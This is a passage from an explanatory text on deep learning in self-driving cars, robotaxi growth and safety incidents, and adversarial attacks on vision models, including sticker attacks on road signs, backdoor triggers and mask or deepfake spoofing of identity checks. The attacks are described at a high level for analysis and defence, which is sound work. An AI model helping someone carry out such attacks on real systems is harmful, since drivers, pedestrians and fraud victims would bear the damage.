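Most self-driving systems divide the work into stages. Perception software takes readings from cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and, on many driverless cars, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and turns them into a list of nearby objects, lanes and signs. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, and control software converts them into commands for the steering, motor and brakes.

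Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, and a pedestrian 40 metres ahead is two metres from its lane and walking towards it. The car's perception software detects a person and estimates their position and walking speed, which is 1.4 metres a second. Its prediction software predicts that the person will be in the lane in about a second and a half. The car would get there in just under three seconds, so its planning software commands a stop. Firm braking takes about 19 metres, so the car has 21 metres, or a second and a half, to start braking.

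A perception network can miss a pedestrian in one camera frame without causing harm if it detects them in the next, a fraction of a second later. But if it misses them for two seconds, the car can no longer stop in time, however good its planning software is. Another type of sensor might still detect the pedestrian, which is one reason to use several kinds.

Developers first used deep networks for perception, the part of driving that most resembles the ImageNet contest, and later for prediction and planning. Control often still relies on ordinary formulas because engineers already understand how a car responds to its brakes and steering.

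An end-to-end network replaces most of the separate stages in a driving system. It takes in camera images and outputs a steering command or a path, and engineers train it largely on recordings of people driving. When perception and planning are separate, planning can use only what perception passes on. If perception's output has no place for the fact that a pedestrian is looking at a phone, planning never gets that information, but an end-to-end network can learn to use it.

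Mistakes are harder to trace in an end-to-end network. When a car with separate stages fails to brake for a pedestrian, engineers can check whether the pedestrian was on the list of detected objects. An end-to-end network may produce no such list, and engineers cannot easily add a firm rule to it, such as stopping at every red light. Some developers compromise by training the stages together while keeping some intermediate results that engineers can read.

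### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct any mistake. At level 3 the driver may look away in certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted area. A display that only shows the current speed limit counts as level 0, even if it uses a deep network.

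A car's automation level depends on who is responsible for the driving, and a buyer can learn little about the software from it. A car that needs a driver to supervise it could run networks similar to those in a car with an empty driver's seat, but the supervising driver is a safeguard that the driverless car lacks.

Driverless taxis still need some human help. Waymo's remote staff helped its stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September 2026, or about four times for every 100 rides, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

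### ALVINN and the problem of copying good drivers

*ALVINN* (1989), by Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University, described the first well-known neural network to steer a road vehicle, in this case a van. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, a coarser grid of laser distance readings and one value for the brightness of the road. These 1,217 numbers went to a single middle layer of 29 units. Of the 46 output units, 45 stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van steered in the direction whose unit responded most strongly.

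Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes. It then drove a test van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny weather, at half a metre a second, which is slower than walking pace. The network only followed the road and had no means of dealing with traffic.

Later versions learned from recordings of a person driving, a method that has had the same problem ever since. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of getting back to it. Once the van drifts a little, the network receives pictures unlike those it learned from, so it steers worse and the van drifts further. To counter this, Pomerleau shifted the recorded pictures sideways, as if the van were off course, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back.

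The chip company NVIDIA used the same idea with a much larger network. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues recorded people driving with three cameras behind the windscreen. The left and right cameras recorded roughly the view from a car too far to one side. The engineers labelled those pictures with a corrected steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

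The network had five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 250,000 weights. Its output was 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn in metres. A 50-metre radius gives 0.02, and a straight road gives 0, whereas r itself would be infinite. About 72 hours of recorded driving were enough to train it, without any labels for lane markings.

NVIDIA reported that the car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The calculation counted each intervention as six seconds of human driving. A score of 98% therefore means one intervention every five minutes, which was good for a research car but far from adequate for a driverless taxi. The car also drove ten miles on a multi-lane highway with no interventions.

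Waymo's researchers found that a network trained only to copy human drivers still failed in difficult situations, even with 30 million examples. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky (who had also built AlexNet) and Ogale trained the network to plan the car's driving. Separate perception software supplied it with a simplified overhead drawing of the road. To address the failures, the team added artificial examples in which the car had strayed off course, and they penalised the network for collisions and for leaving the road.

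### Networks in cars on sale

Carmakers had a simpler use for deep learning, in cameras that find lanes, vehicles and signs. These cameras can help a driver who is already watching the road, even if they sometimes make mistakes.

Reading traffic signs was among the first tasks on which convolutional networks did better than people. In a German contest in 2011, a year before AlexNet, a Swiss team led by Dan Cireşan built a network that correctly identified 99.46% of the signs, compared with 98.84% for the average person. The contest was easier than reading signs on the road, because each sign had already been found and cropped out of a larger picture.

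The Israeli company Mobileye, which supplies camera chips and software to many carmakers, was using deep networks for some of its functions by 2015. That October, Tesla switched on Autopilot, which used a Mobileye chip to help steer cars on motorways. Tesla began replacing Mobileye's software with its own networks a year later.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, looked for camera-based sign recognition in the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023. They found it for 13 brands, which by their figures sold about 10.7 million of the 13 million vehicles sold by all 15 that year. They found no evidence of it for Chevrolet or Subaru, but that does not prove that those brands lack the feature.

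The number of cars with the feature must be lower than 10.7 million, because a brand may offer it only on some models or as an extra. Some of these systems also may not use a deep network. BMW sold a car that read speed-limit signs in 2008, before deep learning became popular, and Wang and colleagues say only that such systems "increasingly rely" on deep networks. The count is therefore good evidence that camera-based assistance is common in new cars, but weaker evidence that the assistance uses deep learning. New cars also take many years to replace old ones, and the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old.

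Tesla extended its use of neural networks from perception to driving decisions. In early 2024 it began sending customers version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to the release notes, a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Outsiders cannot check how complete the replacement was. Despite its name, the software was still driver assistance, because customers had to watch the road.

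Tesla also started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025. In March 2026, the service still operated only in Austin, and only a limited number of its cars ran without a human safety monitor, Levin reports in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo began a paid taxi service near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, usually with a trained employee at the wheel. In October 2020 it began offering the general public there rides without an employee in the car. The service stayed small for several years.

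Waymo provided 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to a company figure in Liberal.gr's Greek news report *Waymo*. Levin puts the number at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026. Weekly rides thus grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven, although the increases were similar in size, at 200,000 and 250,000. Waymo's funding announcement, *Accelerating our global growth*, reports 15 million rides in 2025 and 20 million since the company began, so most of its experience with passengers was very recent.

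These numbers are tiny compared with the taxi business, though large for a driverless service. Liberal.gr notes that customers of the ride-hailing company Uber take more than a million rides an hour, so Uber would need less than half an hour to provide as many rides as Waymo provides in a week.

California's regulator publishes ride figures for the state, which provide an outside check on Waymo's announcements. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was the busiest month so far, with 50% more rides than September 2025, but the weekly rate was only 8% above the previous peak, in April. Rides had fallen in the summer, when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months.

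### Can it reach a million rides a week?

Levin reports that Waymo's co-chief executive set a target of one million rides a week by the end of 2026. The company will probably miss it. California provided about 330,000 of roughly 500,000 weekly rides in the spring, and the rest of the country provided about 170,000. To reach the target with California at 357,000, the other states would have to provide about 643,000, nearly four times their spring total.

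Waymo has since expanded to 13 metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, adding Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September. The four million monthly trips in Herger's title would be about 930,000 a week, close to the target. But Waymo doesn't publish exact fleet numbers, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with other reports about its fleet.

Liberal.gr reports that Waymo had about 3,000 cars, based on filings from December 2025. At 500,000 rides a week, each car would have averaged about 24 rides a day. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. At 24 rides a day each, those cars could provide about 670,000 rides a week. Providing a million rides a week would require an average of 36 rides a day per car, counting cars under repair.

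Waymo reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of the year. With that many, it could reach a million rides a week with only 18 rides a day per car. But the company would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks and immediately find passengers for the added cars. Finding passengers may be harder, judging by California, where Waymo's mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters while rides fell 3%. The share of miles driven without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard offers several possible reasons, including that the fleet was growing faster than demand and that cars were preparing for new areas. A million rides a week looks more realistic for 2027.

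### Robotaxis in China

Apollo Go, owned by the internet company Baidu, is China's largest driverless taxi service. In early 2026 Baidu and Uber announced that Apollo Go had recently passed 250,000 rides a week. Baidu (2026) later reported 3.2 million fully driverless rides for the first quarter, or about 250,000 a week. That was half of Waymo's rate in March and more than double Apollo Go's rate a year earlier.

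On 31 March more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding their passengers. Police suspected a system fault. According to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, regulators then stopped issuing the licences that companies need to add cars or enter new cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan closed during the investigation. Rivals kept running their existing cars. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that the authorities began allowing new robotaxis again in July.

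Baidu gave no total for rides in its next two quarterly reports, so we can't tell from them how much business the service lost, but it did give distances. Apollo Go's cars drove about 34 million kilometres between July and September, according to Baidu's third-quarter results, and by October the service was in 30 cities, some only for testing. Over the same three months, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles (about 54 million kilometres) in California alone. Both figures can include driving without passengers, so they are only a rough guide to the size of the services.

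Pony.ai, another Chinese operator, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and planned to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. Its fleet was about two-thirds the size of Waymo's. Fleet size is a poor guide to the number of rides, though, because it includes cars waiting for customers.

### Face recognition, medicine and driving compared

The table shows the time from a research result that made a product look possible to an early product, and from that early product to wide use. A product is in wide use here if it is an ordinary purchase or service for a large part of its intended public.

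| Field | Research result | Early product | Wide use | Years for each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2014 | 2017 | 2018 | 3, then 1 |
| Medical imaging | 2016 | 2018 | Not established by 2026 | 2, then at least 8 |
| Driver assistance | 2011 | 2015 | By 2023 | 4, then at most 8 |
| Driverless taxis | 2016 | 2020 | Not reached by 2026 | 4, then at least 6 |

In face recognition, the gap between research and product runs from DeepFace, which nearly matched people at comparing faces, to Apple's Face ID, which used neural networks to unlock the iPhone X. Some companies used deep networks for faces before Face ID, so the gap may be shorter. By the end of 2018, tens of millions of people had phones with Face ID, and the leading suppliers in NIST's test had all switched to convolutional networks. Police forces and border agencies may have taken longer.

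The medical dates are those of Gulshan and colleagues' study of eye photographs and the authorisation of IDx-DR, which performs the same kind of task. In January 2017, the FDA had already cleared a deep-learning program from the company Arterys that measured the heart in scans. Using that program instead would shorten the first gap to weeks, because Gulshan and colleagues' study appeared only at the end of November 2016. The manufacturer's claim of more than 1,000 clinics for IDx-DR shows real use, but not that such software has become a normal part of care.

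The dates for driver assistance start with the German sign contest and continue with Autopilot, although Autopilot's main task was steering. The last date is the year of the car sales that Wang and colleagues studied. Sign recognition may have become common before then, and some of the systems they counted may have used older methods instead of deep learning.

The starting date for driverless taxis is the most debatable. The count starts in 2016, when NVIDIA's car showed that a modern network could steer on public roads, although it did not drive as well as a person and Waymo built its taxis differently. It ends four years later, in 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Counting from ALVINN in 1989 would give 31 years instead. By 2026 passengers could find such taxis in dozens of cities worldwide, but most people still lived nowhere near one.

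The first step took two to four years in every row, so a lack of working networks does not explain the later differences. Phone makers and carmakers could add a network to products people were already buying. A clinic has to change how it treats patients and find a way to get paid for the test. A robotaxi company needs permission, vehicles and support staff in each new city, and nobody in the car can correct the car's mistakes.

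## Why does an attack matter when these systems are already accurate?

Accuracy figures measure how a system performs on ordinary inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs that it gets wrong. One such input may cause errors in every copy of the software, the wrong answer may look like any other answer, and the person checking it may trust the machine too much. There is evidence for all of this, though most of it comes from accidents. The best-known injuries and wrongful arrests involved no attacker, so it is fair to ask whether attacks on models deserve much attention.

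### Average and worst-case accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model gets right. Worst-case accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed to each picture. For a model f, pictures xᵢ with right answers yᵢ, and changes r no larger than ε:

- average accuracy = share of pictures for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ
- worst-case accuracy = share of pictures for which f(xᵢ + r) = yᵢ for every allowed r

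Worst-case accuracy can be far lower than average accuracy. It can never be higher, because the allowed changes include leaving the picture as it is. In Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten-digit test, the error rate under attack was 89.4%, so the network's worst-case accuracy for changes of that size was at most 10.6%. A better attack might have lowered it further.

An attacker who cannot calculate which input will fool a system can still improve the odds by trying many. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000. If 1,000 strangers try it independently, the probability that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Limiting the number of tries removes most of this advantage.

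Cars can also do well on average and badly in unusual situations. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes a Waymo car that drove onto the shoulder of a freeway to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, considers the cars very capable in normal conditions but less so when something unexpected happens. Police roadblocks are too rare to affect the average much, but an attacker could create a rare situation on purpose.

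Worst-case accuracy matters less if hardly anybody attacks. Let q be the share of inputs that are attacks, s the attack success rate and e the error rate on ordinary inputs. The overall error rate is then

(1 − q)·e + q·s

If the ordinary error rate e is 0.1% and the attack success rate s is 80%, attacks cause half of all errors when about one input in 800 is an attack. If only one in a million is an attack, ordinary errors outnumber successful attacks by about 1,250 to one. If better accuracy lowers e to 0.01%, attacks cause half of all errors at about one input in 8,000. This comparison counts all errors equally, but an attacker will choose the ones that bring the most money or do the most damage.

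### Copies that share a flaw

In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix within a few minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. Nobody was hurt, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Two cars with the same software are especially likely to make the same mistake, though two human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup.

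In a larger case on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reported the incidents to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company estimated that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect.

A hypothetical fleet helps show the difference between separate faults and a shared flaw. Suppose the fleet provides 500,000 rides a week, about as many as Waymo did in the spring of 2026, and each ride has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fault. The fleet will have a fault about once every two weeks, and the chance of two or more in any given week is only about 9%.

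Suppose someone puts stickers on a road sign so that the software misreads it, and the fleet's cars pass that sign 200 times a day. The stickers keep working until someone removes them or the company changes the software or the routes.

| Time until the stickers stop working | Independent faults across the whole fleet | Misreadings if the stickers always work | Misreadings if they work one time in ten |
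|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.003 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 200 | 20 |
| 2 weeks | 1 | 2,800 | 280 |

A misreading doesn't necessarily cause a crash, because the car may have a map that records the sign or another sensor that detects the traffic. The table also shows that an attack's effect depends heavily on how soon the company notices it. If the first misreading causes a collision, the company might reroute its other cars within the hour. If the cars only drive a little too fast, the stickers could stay up for weeks.

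Shared software can also let a company protect a whole fleet faster than a regulator could change the habits of as many human drivers. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car drove onto a flooded road, and the same day the company restricted where all 3,791 affected cars could drive in bad weather, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

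Correcting the flaw itself takes longer. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the construction lanes, but it didn't finish installing the new software on every driverless car until 29 June, six weeks after the incident. The problem then returned. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions. California barred the cars from its freeways, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide, and a new recall covered 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that most of the cars' violations around stopped school buses came after the date Waymo said it had fixed that problem.

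These were all accidents. An attacker would still have to find a flaw and a practical way to trigger it. A trigger that works on one company's cars might not work on another's, since attacks transfer imperfectly between models. But if a company struggles to remove a known flaw, it may struggle more with an attacker who changes the trigger after each repair.

### Wrong answers without an alarm

A broken camera usually produces an error message, but a network that misreads a picture may not, because it does the same calculations as always and gives an answer in the usual form.

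In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the car's software could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. At that speed, a car travels about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 30 metres to stop under firm braking.

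Just Auto reports that investigators' preliminary findings on the Uber crash described the self-driving system as operating normally, without faults or diagnostic messages. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but this was off while Uber's computer was driving. The crash was an accident, but an attack that confused the same software could also have triggered no fault or diagnostic message.

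Face recognition can give a wrong match a high score. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes a police report that gave 93% confidence that a man who had tried to lure a child from a restaurant was Robert Dillon. Dillon lived about 300 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work. According to his lawsuit, the police searched with photos an officer had taken of a security screen with a phone, and the face in them was blurred and partly in shadow. The 93% was a similarity score, which is not the probability that a match is right.

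Some errors are easy to notice, such as one that makes a car stop in the middle of a junction. Engineers can also add checks. In Tempe, for instance, the software could have issued a warning when it failed to settle on what it had detected. The lack of warnings is therefore a result of how these products are built and could change, but a buyer should not assume that a product will report its own mistakes.

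### People who trust the machine

The operator at the wheel of the Uber car was supposed to watch the road, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

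People can also fail while paying attention because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray pictures of the breast) and rate how suspicious each one looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

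| Radiologists' experience | Right ratings when the suggestion was right | Right ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap may be because the right suggestions helped. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

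*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, tested a commercial product. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain twice, once with the software and once without. On scans where the software marked a dangerous bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings with the software and 19 of 30 without it. For moderately experienced readers the count was 14 with the software and 18 without, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. Experience seems to help, although the two studies differ on how much.

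The effect was milder in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading ordinary X-rays. Wrong feedback from the AI lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, or 9.6 for students, while right feedback raised it by 13.4. If the software is right 90% of the time, those figures give an average gain of about 11.6 points, so trusting it is sensible. An attacker can exploit that trust because the software is always wrong on the scans the attacker has successfully altered.

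A machine's mistake can also spoil a check that appears independent. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* reports that, according to Dillon's lawsuit, police put his picture in a photo line-up for a witness. The search had picked him from a huge database because he looked like the suspect, so he was likely to look more like the suspect than the others in the line-up did. The witness chose him, but that choice added much less evidence than it seemed to.

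### How much harm accidents have done

Accidents give an idea of what an attacker could achieve by causing the same failure on purpose. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then dragged her to the side of the street because its software made it pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise stopped its driverless fleet on 26 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. The company then recalled 950 vehicles whose software could have caused the same failure.

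US police have wrongly arrested people because of false face matches. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* counts at least 15 such people. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts nine documented cases as of March 2026, mostly of Black people, and describes Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail. Both counts are minimums, because people who are wrongly arrested may never learn that police used face recognition.

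Written rules have not always prevented this. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to her lawsuit, state policy there forbids officers to rely on a face recognition match alone (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar lawsuit to go ahead, ruling that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI match (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

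In medicine, recalls are the easiest failures to count. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of these, which covered about 935,000 units. About 43% of all the recalls happened within a year of the device's clearance. Recalls are only a rough guide to harm, since manufacturers also recall devices that have not hurt anyone, and a wrong reading that nobody notices doesn't lead to a recall.

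### The case for spending elsewhere

Attacks on models may do less harm than accidents, bias and ordinary hacking, and money a company spends on preventing them can't go toward those other problems. Someone who wants to falsify a diagnosis could steal a password and edit the patient's report without calculating changes to a scan. Making the model harder to fool would not stop that person. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies an attack for security reasons should offer at least one convincing example of a real system and an attacker with a motive.

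Data on medical devices give this objection some support. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices. Of the recalled devices, 12 had problems with how people used them, 11 had software problems and 10 had output problems, with some devices in more than one group. Those numbers are too close to rank the causes, but better staff training could prevent some failures. Bias also harms people without any attacker. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Rite Aid's false facial recognition matches fell disproportionately on customers in non-white neighbourhoods, and that staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

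Some spending helps against both accidents and attacks. A detective who checks where a suspect was on the day of the crime can catch a false match whether the cause was a blurred picture or a deliberate disguise. A robotaxi company that can reroute its whole fleet in an hour limits the damage from both a flooded road and stickers on a sign. Deciding whether to spend is harder when the work protects only against attacks, such as testing a system on images altered to fool it.

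Past harm is an incomplete guide to whether a system needs testing against attacks. Accident rates usually change gradually, but attacks can multiply once someone finds a cheap and profitable method, whatever their current rate. Attackers' motives also differ between products. A thief who fools a bank's face check can take money from the account, while someone who puts stickers on a road sign usually gains nothing. The bank therefore has more reason to pay for this testing than a robotaxi company does.

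## What do surveys of the research find?

The surveys show most firmly that researchers have fooled many kinds of models, including ones that process faces, road scenes, text and speech. They contain much less information about how often criminals attack products, because they cover published papers and criminals rarely publish their attacks. Two recent surveys of attacks on self-driving vehicles also find that researchers often tested one part of the software, frequently on recorded data, without checking whether the error would make a whole vehicle do something dangerous.

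### How researchers write a survey

A literature survey is a paper that collects and classifies published research. In a narrative survey, the authors pick the papers they consider important. Akhtar and Mian's narrative survey describes attacks mostly in the order they appeared, and it thanks several colleagues for suggesting papers to include. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) is also a narrative survey and covers 202 papers. Experts can choose well, but another team cannot repeat their selection, and a reader cannot tell whether they left out results that did not fit.

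In a systematic survey, the authors state how they searched for papers and which ones they kept. For *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) searched research databases for phrases such as "LiDAR spoofing", then checked the reference lists of the papers they found and newer papers that cited them. This gave them 124 candidates. They removed papers that were off topic or from outside 2019–2025, read the rest in full and kept 48. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of computer security survey that reorganises a field as well as summarising it.

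Stated selection rules still leave room for judgement. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, listed 27 conferences and journals to search, but also added papers from elsewhere that they thought relevant. Rules can also exclude important evidence. Khan and colleagues collected only peer-reviewed papers, which excluded sources such as a police report on a fraud or a carmaker's private test.

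A survey can also organise a field without covering all of it. Bae and colleagues reviewed security and privacy together in 2018. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) do the same on a larger scale for NIST in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, drawing on published research, conversations with experts and their own work. They say their taxonomy is not exhaustive. The field is so large that a taxonomy could hardly cover it all, since they count more than 11,354 papers on the subject in one public archive between 2021 and July 2024, or nearly nine a day.

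| Survey | Scope | Papers | How the authors chose them | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian (2018) | Attacks on image models, and defences | No total in the introduction | Own judgement | Changes too small to notice can fool many image models |
| Huang and colleagues (2018) | Proofs, tests, attacks and explanations for deep networks | 202 | Own judgement | Methods that prove a network safe work only on small networks or give approximate answers |
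| Vassilev and colleagues (2025) | Security and privacy attacks on AI of all kinds | Not exhaustive | Own judgement, with expert advice | The best defences against evasion cost accuracy or computing time |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Sensor attacks on cars, ground robots and drones | 121, from 2015–2025 | Named conferences and journals, plus additions | Fooling one component does not guarantee harm |
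| Khan and colleagues (2026) | Attacks on the perception systems of cars | 48, from 2019–2025 | Stated search and filters | Few studies attack several sensors together or test in the real world |

### A weakness that keeps turning up

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the earliest work to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to get past the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues, working independently of Szegedy and colleagues, found a way to attack models using gradients.

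Researchers have since attacked models for many other kinds of data. Carlini and Wagner altered sound recordings so that they sounded almost the same, but speech recognition software transcribed them as whatever text the attackers chose. Other teams have fooled software that classifies videos or detects malicious programs. The difficulties depend on the kind of data. An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but a malicious program must still run after it is changed.

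Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated a single small pattern that made an image-recognition network misread most of the pictures they added it to. The pattern also worked on networks with other designs. An attacker with such a pattern would not need to calculate a new one for each picture.

Larger changes to an image do not always make an attack more successful. Akhtar and Mian describe tests in which Kurakin and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet photographs. The error rate was between 63% and 69% whether each pixel could change by 2 of the 256 brightness steps or by 32. One likely reason is that this method never updates its gradient as the picture changes.

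Many teams have demonstrated working attacks on different models and tasks. This is good evidence of a widespread weakness, even if researchers publish only their successes, because one working attack proves that a particular model has the weakness, however many failed attempts go unpublished.

Proving that a model does not have the weakness is much harder. Huang and colleagues explain that a failed attack gives no assurance that a better one would also fail. Verification methods try to prove that every picture within a chosen distance of the original gets the same answer, or to find one that doesn't. In 2018, these calculations were feasible for large networks only in approximate form. Researchers have since extended the methods to larger networks, but Vassilev and colleagues still list heavy computing demands and poor scaling among the methods' limits.

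Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences. The inventors had often tested their defences against weak attacks. A high score in the paper that introduces a defence may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to the defence itself.

### Which attacks researchers have shown in each field

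The table gives examples from surveys by Vassilev, Zhang, Khan and their colleagues. "Research model" means that researchers attacked a model in a study, and "real crime" means that somebody used the attack against a product for gain. A dash means that the table has no example from these surveys, though the attack may still work.

| Attack | Face recognition | Medical imaging | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
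| Evasion | Research model: printed glasses frames. Product, in real crime: masks, videos and deepfakes | – | Research model: stickers on road signs |
| Poisoning without a trigger | – | Research model, but for tables of health data rather than images | – |
| Backdoor | Research model: sunglasses or earrings as the trigger | – | Research model: traffic cones as the trigger |
| Slowing the model down | – | – | Research model: false objects that overload the tracking software |
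| Privacy attacks, such as membership inference | – | Research model, but for tables of health data rather than images | – |
| Model stealing | – | – | – |

The medical column is nearly empty because general surveys sort attacks by method, and the two specialised surveys here cover vehicles. Vassilev and colleagues take the healthcare examples in their overview of data types from tables, such as lists of patients' measurements. Networks that analyse scans process pixels, so they have more in common with the image models in the other two columns than with models that process tables.

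The criminal cases involve the identity-checking company ID.me. Vassilev and colleagues report that the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020 by people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, or used deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI) or pictures of other people. The count does not show how many attempts succeeded. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs and fake driving licences to get through ID.me's checks as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

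There is less evidence on driving. In their introduction, Vassilev and colleagues list cases of altered images making autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes, but they don't say in the text whether those vehicles were on sale. Their main examples of real-world evasion involve face recognition, malicious software and phishing pages (fake websites built to steal passwords). They describe no criminal attack on a car in that discussion.

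The phishing example provides rare evidence of what actual attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues studied 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, about 2% of the pages. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping, covering or blurring parts of an image, rather than calculating the changes with the methods common in research papers. The sample leaves out pages that the detector confidently accepted, so more sophisticated attacks could have escaped notice. Still, a company that tested its product only against calculated changes could overlook the tricks that attackers were already using.

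### From a fooled sensor to a dangerous car

In 2018 Akhtar and Mian wrote that almost every laboratory attack they reviewed could significantly affect deep learning in practice. Zhang and colleagues examined how attacks on deep learning could affect what a vehicle does. Two specialists separately drew a graph for each attack, tracing the steps from the attacker's action to the vehicle's behavior, and then settled their differences. Each link in a graph has a condition, such as an error lasting for several camera frames or a false object appearing close to the vehicle.

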